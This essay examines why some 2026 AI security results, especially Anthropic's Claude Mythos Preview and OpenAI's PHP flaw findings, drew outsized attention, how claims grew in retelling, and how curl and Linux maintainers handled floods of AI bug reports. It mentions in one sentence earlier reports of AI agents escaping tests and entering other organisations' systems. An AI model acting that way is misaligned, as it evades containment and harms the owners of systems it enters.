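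CERT/CC says that a branded flaw is no more dangerous "in any technical sense", but that publicity can force software makers to change the order of their work. Its answer to whether such branding is good for security is "Maybe". Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Axios that companies without a mature process for setting priorities fix branded flaws first because they want an answer when customers ask.

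Suppose a hospital's technicians can install and test ten fixes a week, and a famous flaw takes up six of them because it affects so many machines. This is probably the right choice if the flaw is as serious as Heartbleed. But if its publicity exaggerates the danger, as Badlock's did, six other fixes have to wait for little benefit, and one of them may be for a flaw that criminals are already using. Organisations have little time for such mistakes because, according to Verizon's data, they already leave most of the flaws in CISA's catalogue at least partly unfixed.

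Publicity can also make useful advice harder to find. System administrators use online forums to warn each other about patches that cause problems. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023), a study of those discussions, excluded Meltdown and Spectre because intense media coverage had attracted so many other people that they drowned out the administrators.

A software maker that thinks a flaw is getting too much attention can publish a clear account of what the flaw does and whom it affects. CERT/CC advises against trying to suppress the story, because legal threats usually attract more publicity. Such threats also encourage other researchers to examine the company's products and make them less willing to report flaws privately.

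## Why some AI security results attract far more attention than others

Technical merit alone can't explain why some AI security results attract far more attention than others. In April 2026, central bankers and finance ministers were discussing Claude Mythos Preview within days of its announcement. In October, Anthropic showed that a newer model could break out of Chrome and copy the photos from a locked phone. These exploits were at least as impressive technically as anything Anthropic had shown in April, but the news stayed mostly in the security press. Most of the coverage of Claude Opus 4.6's findings in February and OpenAI's Linux work in November also appeared there, although Axios reported on both.

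### From a leak to the finance ministries

The publicity for Mythos began by accident. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* explains that human error and a badly configured publishing system exposed a draft blog post about the model, which called it "a step change" in AI performance. Over the next seven weeks the story moved from the technology press to governments:

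- **26 March:** News of the leak came out, and Anthropic confirmed that the model existed. Shares in security companies fell the next day.
- **7 April:** Anthropic announced the model and Project Glasswing. On the same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of large American banks about it in a private meeting.
- **9 and 10 April:** The press learned of the meeting. White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed it, and the Bank of Canada met the country's main lenders to discuss the same risk.
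- **14 April:** Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey said that regulators had to understand the model's implications quickly.
- **16 and 17 April:** The model came up repeatedly at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where it "added a layer of dread", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026). Canada's finance minister called it a "test case" for how governments react to new technology, as Lord (2026) reported.
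- **22 April:** A group co-chaired by the Bank of England said that the British financial sector was prepared, according to Insurance Journal.
- **23 and 24 April:** India's finance minister met banks and officials about the threat, and a meeting at Japan's financial regulator agreed to set up a working group.
- **13 May:** Thirty-two members of the US House of Representatives, from both parties, asked the government to revisit its cybersecurity policy.

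Official alarm can't have caused the first wave of interest, because the public did not hear about the bank meeting until two days after the announcement, but it probably prolonged that interest. Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) quotes Bailey on when the news arrived: "I think it was last Friday". Anthropic had announced the model on a Tuesday, and reports of the American and Canadian meetings were spreading that Friday. Bailey may have misremembered the day, but the remark suggests that one regulator's alarm contributed to another's.

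Axios reported on the day of the announcement that Anthropic had already briefed the Commerce Department and CISA, so the American officials were not simply reacting to headlines. The bank meeting was easier to hold because many of the bankers happened to be in Washington already for an industry meeting, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Hassett said much the same in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). If the bankers had been at home, Bessent might have warned them by telephone, which would have been much less newsworthy.

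The coverage also implied a closer link to banks than Anthropic's examples showed. Bloomberg noted that none of the examples specifically concerned a financial institution. The closest was a browser exploit that let one website read data from another, and Anthropic gave the victim's bank as an example of the second site.

### What frightened investors

Share prices are one of the few reactions that anyone can measure to the decimal point, but they don't measure public danger. B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026) describes a sharp fall in February, after Anthropic introduced an experimental tool that scans code for flaws and suggests fixes. ShareCompare (2026) gives the falls after the Mythos leak:

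| Company | Monday after the February code scanner | 27 March, after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Down nearly 10% | Down 5.4% |
| Zscaler | Down nearly 10% | Down 5.6% |
| Tenable | Down 12% | Down 8.3% |

The March figures date from early in the American trading day, and the falls by the close may have been different. But February's modest tool for defenders seems to have frightened investors about as much as a leak about Anthropic's most powerful model. Investors mainly feared that AI companies would take customers from security companies, and the February tool competed directly with them. In March the bank Berenberg pointed out that the abilities under discussion were "not new in principle", because Claude could already look for flaws in code.

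Shares in cybersecurity companies fell again after the April announcement. CRN said in *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* that this might surprise some people, since CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Anthropic's partners. News of the falling shares then became part of the Mythos story, so even people with no interest in software flaws could see that something had happened.

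### Counting the attention

Few published figures show how much attention Mythos received, and they are hard to compare. *System Card*, a thread by be7a on the technology forum Hacker News about Anthropic's report on the model, had 524 points and 373 comments after eight hours. These counts understate the discussion because Project Glasswing and the model's security tests had separate threads.

The media-monitoring company Medianet found that Claude received more than 80% as much Australian news coverage as ChatGPT in March and April. Claude's score for Australian Google searches rose from almost nothing to 28, while ChatGPT's held at 85. Medianet attributes this rise to Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisement and its contract dispute with the Pentagon, rather than to Mythos. The advertisement alone led to a 32% jump in app downloads.

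SME Channels' *Anthropic's Claude Mythos gains influencer attention as cybersecurity disruptor* reports a third measure, from the research company GlobalData. In the second week of April, Anthropic dominated discussion among the influential accounts that GlobalData follows, but the article doesn't give the number of posts.

There seem to be no comparable figures for the October exploits, the Linux flaws or the Opus 4.6 findings. Judging by who talked about it and where, Mythos got far more attention than these results, but how much more is unknown.

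### Did Mythos deserve it?

If Mythos Preview had been far more important than everything else, that would largely explain the extra attention. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated the size of the advance by combining about 15 hacking tests into one index and comparing the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

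Most of those tests measure exploit writing. Epoch AI found it much less clear that the model was better at finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on finding them had also risen sharply. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as many runs.

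Mythos Preview deserved more attention than Opus 4.6 because Opus 4.6 could hardly write exploits. It is harder to argue that Mythos Preview deserved more attention than the October model, which succeeded at a kind of remote attack on Linux that Mythos Preview had failed at.

### Four comparisons

Several things might make an AI security result famous. The company may call its model too dangerous to release, or claim to have broken into every major system. The result may be the first of its kind, or appear to need no human help. Officials may warn about it, ordinary people may be at risk, the company may be well known, or the story may be easy to repeat. Nearly all of these were true of Mythos, so it is impossible to tell from that case alone which of them mattered. Comparing it with similar results helps a little, though no two results differ in only one way.

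| More famous result | Less famous result | What the comparison mainly tests | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Opus 4.6 findings, February | Withholding the model | Working exploits, a broader claim, official alarm and an earlier leak |
| Mythos Preview, April | OpenAI's findings, June | A famous company | April came first, and OpenAI was also launching products |
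| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic's exploits, October | Autonomy and danger to ordinary users | Novelty, official alarm and the availability of fixes |
| PHP flaws, October | OpenAI's Linux flaws, November | Official alarm | Remote attacks, a leak and websites going offline |

Withholding a model may make it famous, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 to the public, and the roughly 500 serious flaws it found in open-source software did not prompt a meeting of bank chiefs. Two months later, Anthropic refused to release Mythos Preview, and such a meeting took place the same day. However, Mythos Preview could also do something that Opus 4.6 could not. The model in the October comparison was also unreleased, and hardly anyone outside the security profession seemed to care.

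The difference may lie in how prominent the decision to withhold the model was. In April that decision was the main news, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a model card, the long report on a model's abilities, without selling the model. In October the exploits were the main news, and the model's status was a detail. The April decision was also less dramatic than it sounded, since Logan Graham of Anthropic told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make that version generally available. Hassett, however, said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out", which made a company's decision sound like a government precaution.

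Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, so readers could tell that their own computers were included. On 22 June OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced serious flaws in major browsers, network equipment and operating systems. The details in The Hacker News (2026) include 34 vulnerabilities in FreeBSD, five exploitable ones in Chrome's JavaScript engine and ten in Safari. Anthropic's best-known example in April was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, and OpenAI's list also included an OpenBSD flaw, which was 23 years old.

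A broad claim does not seem to be enough to make a result famous. OpenAI's announcement made one too, but it was not nearly as famous as Anthropic's. That comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI's announcement came eleven weeks later, presented the findings as evidence for new products that help companies fix flaws, and never summed up its list in one phrase that covered everybody. The October exploits, which hit Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, are a better test of breadth, and they did not become famous either.

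Anthropic's April findings drew more attention than OpenAI's June findings even though OpenAI was better known, so the developer's fame alone doesn't explain the difference. In a March 2026 Caltech survey, 74% of registered American voters had heard of OpenAI and 47% had heard of Anthropic. However, Anthropic announced Mythos alongside Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, and at least 92% of those voters had heard of each of these companies. Someone who didn't know Anthropic could still conclude that a model must be serious if Apple and Google were working together because of it.

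Being early probably helped the Mythos announcement get attention. By October, readers had already heard that an Anthropic model could hack every major browser, so a demonstration that it could really be done may have sounded like old news, even though it was much better evidence. An announcement can also seem new when its parts are not. OpenAI had held back its GPT-2 language model in 2019 over fears of misuse, and on the day of the Mythos announcement the programmer Simon Willison wrote that GPT-5.4 already had "a strong reputation" for finding security flaws. The Mythos announcement was new in combining a withheld model with skill at finding such flaws.

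Apparent autonomy may make a story more frightening, but these results give little reason to think that it decides which stories spread. Graham described Mythos Preview as "extremely autonomous", and many people repeated the idea of a machine that hacks alone. But Anthropic also said that the October exploits involved little human help, and OpenAI's Linux search was largely automatic. Human researchers directed much of the PHP work, and it still became world news.

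**Danger to ordinary users.** The October exploits worked against an ordinary browser and a locked phone, so they should have been the most alarming to the public. But Anthropic described them in the past tense, and most of the flaws had fixes by then, so readers had little to fear or do. The news also came less than a week after the PHP emergency, while security reporters and system administrators were still busy dealing with it.

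### Two flaws and 948

OpenAI was involved in both the PHP and the Linux findings and publicised them about two weeks apart. The number of exploited flaws does not explain why the PHP findings attracted more attention, since there were two in PHP and 948 in Linux.

The PHP flaws were far more urgent because strangers could use them remotely, while the Linux flaws required prior access to the machine. The disruption was also visible to people who had never heard of PHP, because they could try to open a government page and find that it didn't work. Reuters' *Govt Websites Go Dark After AI-Discovered Flaw Sparks Security Scramble* (2026) reported that the Dutch, French, Danish and Finnish governments had taken sites offline, and Sabin added that some services at Wikipedia and the forum 4chan had gone down too.

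Officials caused some of this disruption. Ortutay (2026), in *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw*, reported that the FBI had advised operators to take their websites offline if they could not update them at once. Official alarm therefore added authority to the story and also produced the blank pages that people noticed. Of all the candidate causes, official alarm best separates the famous results from the others. Both the Mythos announcement and the PHP flaws led governments to tell other institutions to act, while the quieter results apparently did not.

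That doesn't prove that the alarm caused the attention. Officials are more likely to speak up when a flaw is severe, and severe flaws also attract reporters. The order of events helps answer the question for Mythos, but not for PHP, where the warnings, the patch and the first news stories appeared within hours of each other.

The PHP story might have drawn wide attention even without AI, as Heartbleed did in 2014. But AI gave reporters in 2026 a second story, which they put in their headlines. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) blamed a "cyber emergency" on bugs discovered with OpenAI's technology, and Time magazine ran *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026). Readers had also seen months of reports about AI agents that escaped tests and got into other organisations' systems, which Ortutay says had raised doubts about whether the technology can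 be developed safely.

### What happens to a claim as people repeat it

A story is easier to repeat if the listener needs no technical knowledge to see why it matters. Schneier on Security called the examples in the Mythos announcement a "barrage of hair-raising anecdotes". SME Channels prints seven posts from GlobalData's collection, which give some idea of what people repeated. Four mention that Anthropic was holding the model back, and a fifth calls it "unreleased". Only one repeats the claim about every major system, one mentions the 27-year-old flaw, and none mentions the bank meeting.

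Seven posts that somebody else selected are very weak evidence, but they fit the idea that "too dangerous to release" was the part that spread most, probably because listeners could form an opinion of the model from it without knowing any facts about software. Opus 4.6's results were easy to state (an AI found 500 serious flaws), but a listener would have to know whether 500 is a lot.

Claims can also become exaggerated as people repeat them. Axios reported that Mythos Preview had reproduced vulnerabilities and written proofs of concept for them on the first attempt in 83.1% of cases. It separately reported that the model had found bugs in every major operating system and browser. One investor's post combined the two statements, implying that the model had exploited 83.1% of the bugs it had found in everybody's computer. Both statements came from Anthropic's announcement, but Anthropic had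 not made the combined claim.

The PHP figures changed in a similar way. A security executive told the Associated Press that PHP runs about 70% of websites whose programming language is known, and that not all of them were vulnerable. The headline of Jacobson's article, *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw* (2026), gives the figure as "70% of the internet's websites". A reader could reasonably take this to mean that hackers could get into seven out of ten websites. Sabin's article said that hackers could "easily exploit" the flaws, and readers had to continue past the first few paragraphs to reach quotes from researchers who thought an attack needed "an exceptionally complex chain of steps".

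### PromptLock and the 80% paper

Two earlier stories about *ransomware*, which locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment, spread widely before people discovered how little substance the stories had.

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program used a downloadable language model to write its scripts as it ran. ESET said it had not seen PromptLock in any real attack and that the program looked like a proof of concept, but many headlines left this out. Researchers at New York University soon recognised the program as a prototype they had built for a study and uploaded to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files. ESET then updated its account.

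PromptLock was real and may well have been the first program of its kind, but it made news because criminals were thought to be using it. Readers had assumed this from the label "AI-powered ransomware", until a correction made clear that no criminals were involved.

There was much less evidence for the second claim. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) subtitled their working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". It carried the name of MIT's business school, and two of its four authors worked for the security company Safe Security. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered 80.83% of about 2,800 attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

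Critics then examined how the researchers had reached the number. According to Techzine, it was unclear how they had established that AI was involved in any given attack, and the paper referred to malware that had been inactive for years. The researchers appear to have counted an attack as AI-driven if the gang behind it was known to use AI for anything. Even if done accurately, such a count would include attacks in which AI played no part.

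Security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, objected that incident response companies keep finding familiar causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper, as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported, and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

The claim had several advantages over its correction. It came from a famous university, it fitted in a headline, and its two decimal places made it look carefully measured. It also had about seven months to circulate before the withdrawal. Anyone who read Sivesind's article in September would have needed to see a second story to learn that the figure was unsupported.

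Nobody seems to have measured how many people saw each version. Ground News, a site that groups coverage of the same story, counts three sources for the withdrawal under *MIT Sloan published an AI report backed by zero credible data*. That is too low, because The Register, TechRadar, Techzine and Pixel Envy all covered it. The site also lists three articles for a sceptical story about Mythos, under *Anthropic’s Mythos set off a cybersecurity ‘hysteria.’*, but one of them is a defence newsletter that covers several other subjects. Corrections very likely reach fewer people than the claims they correct, since few people look for corrections to stories they already believe, but these counts can't show that.

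### The study nobody has done

There appears to be no controlled study of why some AI security results become famous. The closest work is on AI models in general. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compared Reddit posts from before and after the release of several models. After Claude 4 came out, the share of positive posts rose by 5.3 percentage points and the share of negative posts fell by 10.5 points.

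The study also shows why comparing posts from before and after 7 April would not be enough to explain the attention Mythos received. Anthropic made its programming tool Claude Code publicly available at the same time as Claude 4, and mentions of the tool rose from 13 to 64 per 100 sampled posts. Users were judging the model and the tool together. Similarly, a rise in posts after 7 April could be due to the model, the decision to withhold it, the famous partners or the falling shares.

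A better study would start with a list of AI security results chosen without regard to their fame, including the many that nobody remembers. Assistants would read a short description of each one, with the names removed, and record which of the possible causes were present. The researchers would then count articles, comments and searches over the same number of days for each result, and fit an equation such as

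log(attention) = *a* + *b*₁ × withheld + *b*₂ × official alarm + … + *c* × severity + *d* × competing news

Each *b* estimates how much one cause multiplies attention when the others stay the same. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten results per term in the equation, so eight causes plus severity and competing news would need at least a hundred. The causes would also have to occur in different combinations. If companies withhold only the models that alarm officials, no equation can separate the effect of withholding a model from the effect of official alarm. The researchers should count an official warning as a cause only if it came before the coverage.

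*Claude US Online Discourse Initial Deep Dive*, a report from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, may already contain some of the data. It covers public posts about Claude from January 2024 to 18 August 2026, which includes the Opus 4.6 findings and the Mythos announcement but not the October exploits. Posts about Claude also can't show how people reacted to OpenAI's results.

An experiment could separate causes that always occur together in real life. Researchers would write many versions of one news story about the same flaw, each with a random mix of the eight causes, and ask readers whether they would share it. For example, the company would refuse to release its model in one version and already be selling it in another. If 10% of readers share the story without a particular cause and 13% share it with that cause, the researchers would need roughly 1,800 readers in each group to have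 a good chance of detecting the difference. Each cause would be present for a random half of the readers, so about 3,600 people could test all eight at once. The experiment would measure only readers' responses, not those of the editors who choose front-page stories or of finance ministers, who are too few for a test of this size.

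## How maintainers, security researchers and critics responded

Maintainers judged AI's security work by the reports they received, and security researchers judged it by their own experience using the models. Most critics of the Mythos announcement had access to neither the model nor its unpublished findings, so they relied on Anthropic's account and a few outside tests.

### Curl's worthless reports

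For almost thirty years, Daniel Stenberg has led the development of curl, a file-transfer tool with an estimated thirty billion installations. By July 2025 he was considering ending rewards for vulnerability reports. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", worthless text from a language model, and that only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. Many of the other reports were also poor, and the team often suspected that AI had written them.

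Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. With 20 reports for each genuine flaw, the curl team spent at least 30 hours of work per flaw, and some members had only about three hours a week for the project. The bug bounty had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws since 2019, and a chatbot now let anybody try for a reward with almost no effort.

Stenberg tried milder remedies before ending curl's bug bounty. According to LWN, a news site about Linux, a form that asked people whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the programme would close on 31 January. Tsai notes in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, though, that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred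 good AI reports that had led to corrections.

### Too many good reports

The worthless reports had almost disappeared by April. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, dates the change to March. The end of payments may have helped, but better models are a likelier cause, because maintainers of Linux, Firefox, Django and dozens of other projects described the same trend in a poll. A daily.dev summary of Stenberg's post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*, is the source for the poll and says that about 15–16% of curl's reports were now genuine. In mid-2025 curl had received about two reports a week, which yielded one real flaw every ten weeks. In one April week it received seven reports, one of which was real.

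This helped curl's users but exhausted its maintainers. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) describes spending nearly every day on the list of reports and says his wife had begun to worry about his hours. For each report, somebody had to check the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, work out when the mistake entered the code, and explain it to the public.

The project then accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, reports that the maintainers felt relief within days and that no company bought a support contract out of worry. The team feared it would receive a very large number of reports when it reopened, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted seven in the first week, one of which identified a real, low-severity flaw. An attacker who found a flaw in July would have had an extra month to use it, though Stenberg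 doubted that anyone had.

The rest did not solve the problem. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg announced that from 26 October people should report low- or medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. He admitted that this gives attackers more time to exploit unfixed flaws, and accepted the risk only because the flaws are minor.

By 17 November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, as many as its bug bounty had produced in six years. A *memory-safe* programming language, which prevents most memory errors, would probably have avoided only 14 of them. The searches of curl therefore found many flaws other than the memory errors that Anthropic's early searches had favoured.

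### What Stenberg made of Mythos

The Linux Foundation offered Stenberg access to Mythos Preview, but he never received it, and someone else ran the model on curl's code. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and judged another to be an ordinary bug. The other three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered. The model also found about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

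In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, and Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better. The comparison is a little unfair to Mythos because the earlier tools had the easier flaws to find, as Stenberg pointed out. Stenberg also wrote that AI tools are far better at finding flaws than traditional analysers, and that projects that don't use them leave flaws for attackers.

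Many people took the single finding as a sign of how thoroughly experts had already examined curl, but later discoveries suggest that the code still contained many flaws. In late May Stenberg expected the next release to bring the year's published total to about thirty, and by mid-November the team had confirmed roughly fifty more. Unless curl's programmers introduced most of those over the summer, the Mythos scan missed dozens. A longer search with the same model might have found many of them.

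Anthropic's later work on curl was uneven. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's OSS Scanner to find one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time. The curl team rated it high severity and brought its next release forward by two weeks, although it thought a successful attack unlikely. In November the team received 45 more reports from the scanner at once. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. One report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

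### Linux gives up on secrecy

Linux's maintainers saw a similar change. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports, recalled receiving two or three a week in about 2024. The number then rose to about ten a week because of AI slop. By early 2026 the team was getting five to ten a day, most of them correct, and had to bring in more maintainers. For the first time, it was also getting duplicate reports every day, as different people found the same bugs.

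In May, Tarreau (2026) proposed rules in *Documentation* for people who use AI to find bugs. Under these rules, they would put a short summary first, leave out speculation about what an attacker might do, and test both a demonstration of the bug and a fix before sending anything. Linus Torvalds wanted to go further and treat any security bug found by AI as already public. Another participant, Joshua Peisach, objected that publishing a bug draws attention to something very few people may know about.

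Tarreau replied by describing a small experiment in which a model on Tarreau's own computer searched the kernel's networking code for one class of bug. Without any hint about where to look, it found a flaw that others had just published. Tarreau argued that if one person's model can find a bug, criminals may already have it. Tarreau still wanted working demonstrations kept private to slow down less skilled attackers.

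The Linux kernel's new rules largely adopt Torvalds's idea. Rudra (2026) reports in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that bugs found by AI now go through the public process with no embargo. The rules arrived with Linux 7.4, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*. They make sense for Linux because so many people search it for bugs, but would suit an obscure library much less well.

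Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, told an audience in August to "ignore the doom marketing" and expect "a rough 18 months". In the slides, *LLMs and the kernel security process* (2026), Kroah-Hartman compares the flood of bugs with earlier ones from fuzzers and static analysis, and warns that even the best models are wrong a quarter of the time. Kroah-Hartman also cites an unnamed person who spent $10,000 and three days searching 200 targets and found 108 verified critical bugs, at about $93 each. If that person's figures are right, projects with fewer maintainers than Linux may have a harder time than Kroah-Hartman predicts.

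By November, the pressure on Linux maintainers showed signs of easing. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) relays a report that the surge in patches may have peaked, and Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports in one part of the kernel.

### Ptacek and the people who sort the reports

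Just before the Mythos announcement, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek predicted that within months AI agents would "drastically alter" how people develop exploits and what it costs (quoted in Willison 2026, *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*). He expected that much of the important research, perhaps most of it, would consist of pointing an agent at source code and asking for zero-days.

Ptacek starts from what a researcher does, which is to look for known types of mistake in a large body of code and then work out whether an attacker could reach and exploit each one. A model has already been trained on a great deal of source code and the published types of bug, and it never gets bored. An exploit either works or fails, so an agent can test its own attempts and keep going until one succeeds.

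Maintainers have to judge whether a reported bug is a vulnerability. That requires knowing how people use the program, and a working demonstration doesn't settle it. Thirty-six of the 45 reports that Anthropic sent to curl described real bugs that the team did not consider vulnerabilities. Stenberg finds that models are still bad at making this distinction, as human reporters are. Samuel (2026), in *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités*, a listener's notes on Kroah-Hartman's talk, adds that telling real kernel bugs from false ones takes great skill with the code concerned, and that the kernel team asks for a patch with each report partly to filter out the false ones.

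Ptacek and the maintainers can therefore both be right. Agents now do much of the searching and a growing share of the exploit writing, but deciding which findings matter has become more work because there are so many more of them.

### The people who hunt for bounties

Bug bounties usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. If ten people with similar models find the same one, nine of them are paid nothing. The daily duplicate reports at Linux suggest that this is a realistic worry for anyone who searches popular software with widely used tools.

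Programmes may also stop paying. In 2025 Stenberg recognised that ending curl's rewards would put off some highly skilled researchers as well as time-wasters. But the project then received more reports than ever, most of them useful, so it has little reason to start paying again. Rarer work such as XBOW's Chrome exploit still pays, but a lone researcher would struggle to match XBOW's preparation. Mosk's figures suggest that independent researchers have so far tended to move to other companies' code rather than give up.

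### Was the Mythos announcement marketing?

Critics who called the announcement marketing usually argued that Anthropic gained from alarm, that outsiders could not check most of its claims, and that cheaper models could do similar things. The first two points were reasonable in April and justified caution. But a company can profit from announcing a real danger, and a claim that nobody can check may still be true, so the case against Mythos depended mostly on the third point.

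Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Mythos's ability to find and exploit software flaws was not new. GPT-4 had exploited known flaws in a 2024 study by Fang and colleagues (which Newport wrongly credits to IBM), and Claude Opus 4.6 had already found 500 unknown ones. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on one benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which Newport called solid incremental progress. Newport suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks, and recommended almost entirely discounting AI companies' claims until others had verified them.

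That benchmark tested whether a model could reproduce known flaws, and the two models differed much less at this than at writing exploits for Firefox. Newport also cited two reports of small models matching Mythos, one from the head of the AI company Hugging Face and one from Fort. A reader pointed out in a comment on the article that both described the same experiment by AISLE, in which researchers had first isolated the flawed code for the models.

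The day after the announcement, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, published *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He wrote that the tested browser had no sandbox, that freely downloadable models could do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. Marcus felt that "we were played", but accepted that the demonstration showed a need for better regulation and technical defences. His point about the sandbox was correct for the Firefox test, but it did not apply to the complete browsers and operating systems that Anthropic said the model had also exploited.

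In the interview *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, security expert Bruce Schneier said that many smaller models were just as capable as Mythos and, more cautiously, that Mythos "might not be" a step change on the evidence so far. His first claim holds up fairly well for finding flaws but poorly for exploiting them.

Most of the evidence from the following months supported Anthropic, including the AI Security Institute's tests, the flaws Mozilla and Microsoft found in their own products, and Anthropic's own study of exploits built from patches. The October exploits came from a newer model, so they confirm Anthropic's general warning more than its specific claims about Mythos Preview.

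### True, fair and profitable

Most of what Anthropic said in April about the model's abilities seems to have been true, but it claimed "thousands" of high-severity flaws before it could have known there were that many. By late May, reviewers had confirmed only 1,094 findings as high or critical severity. They had checked just a small part of the total, so the claim may well have been right.

The presentation was less satisfactory. Anthropic's technical post and system card disclosed the missing sandbox and the heavy reliance on two flaws in the Firefox test. But someone who read only the announcement would have learned that the model had found flaws in every major operating system and browser, and would probably have imagined something worse than the tests showed. Some of the exaggeration came from other people. Newport quotes a column by Thomas Friedman of the New York Times that went far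 beyond Anthropic's examples, warning that if such a tool spread, every criminal and terrorist group could hack any major infrastructure system.

Anthropic clearly benefited from the attention and from the demand for access to its model. But if the announcement was a marketing plan, part of it backfired badly, because in June the US government took the danger seriously enough to restrict the company's newest models.

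### The forecasts of spring 2026

Several people made claims that spring which later events could test.

| Who | Forecast or claim | By early December |
|---|---|---|
| Ptacek | Agents would transform exploit development within months | Largely right, though people still built the harnesses and chose the targets |
| Logan Graham of Anthropic | Other companies would have similar models in 6 to 18 months | Too slow: under a month for some abilities, and about five months for a free model |
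| Stenberg | Curl would publish close to 50 CVEs in 2026 | Probably too low, with 81 flaws confirmed by 17 November |
| Marcus | Mythos was not an immediate threat | Right so far, since none of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report involved a Mythos model |
| Newport | Mythos might be Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks | Wrong, judging by the exploit tests |
| Friedman | If such a tool spread, any criminal could hack any major infrastructure | Not borne out, although GLM-5.3 has been free to download for about three months |
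| Tarreau | The flood of reports might be clearing an old backlog | Unsettled, with signs of a peak in November |

Tarreau offered the last of these as a hope, in a comment that rgmoore (2026) quotes in *Significant raise of reports*. The forecasts about the technology mostly underestimated it, while Friedman overestimated what criminals would do with it. Three months with GLM-5.3 is a short time to judge by, however, and successful attackers don't always get caught.

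Stenberg's clearest change of mind was about AI reports in general. In 2025 Stenberg was collecting examples of slop to show how bad the reports were. By October 2026 people who objected to AI were telling Stenberg to ignore the slop. Stenberg answered that the reports were now usually accurate, and that ignoring a real vulnerability because a machine had found it would betray curl's users.
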